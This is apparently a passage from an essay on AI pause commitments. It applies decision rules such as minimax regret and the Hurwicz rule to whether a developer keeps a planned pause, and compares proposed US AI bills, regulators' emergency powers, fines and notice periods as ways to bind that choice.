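| Build and pause on alarm unless rivals have advanced | 16 | 2 |

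Under both rules, the plan with the escape clause ties with always scaling, because the worst outcome of each is scaling into real danger after rivals have advanced. The plan with the clause also makes the developer pause when rivals have not advanced, but this doesn't improve its ranking under either rule. The Hurwicz rule ranks a pause with no exit above both plans. An expected utility maximiser that puts the probability of real danger at 0.7 would face a loss of 7 from pausing and 13 from scaling, so it would prefer the plan with the clause to all the others.

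### Placing the decision with a regulator

A developer that foresees its own reversal would have reason to accept a device that makes it pause, such as a law. Pausing would also put the developer at less of a disadvantage against any rivals the law covered.

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three serious bills on advanced AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

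| Bill | Who evaluates the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft by Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
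| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards taking the decision away from the developer. It would let the government require companies to set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities, or of the resources that go into them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that the bill would bring civil penalties and emergency powers, so that Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise".

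The bill's power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. Anthropic announced in November that it had already met its own threshold for automated research, so the limits on growth might arrive after the period they are meant to govern.

The emergency powers also need a trigger, and its wording matters as much in a law as in a company's policy. According to a July 2026 summary of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), which predates the bill's latest revision, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could follow a preliminary finding. This would work if the evidence of danger was clear, but if tests leave the danger uncertain for months, as Anthropic's did,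 an official may be no more able to make such a finding than a company would be to announce one.

Handing the decision to a regulator does not remove the inconsistency if the regulator can choose again after an alarm. A regulator that used minimax regret or the Hurwicz rule would face the same remaining options as the developer and could drop the planned pause for the same reasons. To prevent this, the law would have to fix the response to an alarm in advance, or the regulator would need a decision rule that doesn't reverse its own plans.

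Governments also change policy for their own reasons. The Center for American Progress points out that President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new AI models, and that ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos model. This change made the rules stricter, but a government could loosen them just as quickly.

Companies can also influence the laws that would bind them. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessments,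 testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without people, and control over the pace of development.

Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but adds that liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. One advantage of liability over an order to pause is that it leaves the developer free to reconsider if the facts change.

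### The case against binding

A binding device that stops a developer from reversing its plan can also prevent a justified revision. Scaling yields 4 or −16, depending on whether the danger is real. If pausing after an alarm turns out to lose more than 16, for example 20, scaling is better for the developer in either case, but an unconditional order to pause would still require it to pause.

Some of Anthropic's revisions were plausibly justified, such as dropping the stricter safeguards for models that could replicate themselves. A law that copied the 2023 text might have kept that requirement in place for years. GovAI expects today's safety frameworks to become outdated and does not want the industry to settle on one approach too early.

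A fine can be more flexible than an order. Suppose the developer in the pause example must pay a fine if it scales after an alarm. Under minimax regret, or the Hurwicz rule with an index of 0.5, it pauses if the fine is larger than $x-6$, where $x$ is the loss from pausing. A fine of 2 therefore makes it pause when that loss is 7, but not when rivals' progress has raised the loss to 10.

A fine of 6 makes a minimax regret developer pause exactly when the loss from pausing is below 12, which is also when it would have planned to pause at the start. The fine therefore prevents every reversal caused by the loss from pausing, while allowing every revision that a higher loss justifies. For the Hurwicz developer, the right fine is 10. But to set the right fine, a regulator would need to know the developer's payoffs and decision rule, and the developer would have an incentive to exaggerate the loss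 from pausing.

The argument that binding the developer blocks justified revisions also relies on the developer's own payoffs. If a real danger would harm the public far more than the company, the public may reasonably want a pause even when the company has a consistent reason to drop it. Many arguments for regulation have this form, and they would apply equally to a developer that never reversed its plans.

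Another compromise is a notice period, under which a company can change its commitment but the change takes effect some months later. This would restrain a developer that followed the Hurwicz rule, because it would not prefer to scale until after the alarm and would then have to pause until the notice ran out. It would restrain a developer that followed minimax regret less, because that developer would prefer to scale as soon as it started to build, so it could give notice on the first day and be free to scale by the time the tests raised an alarm.
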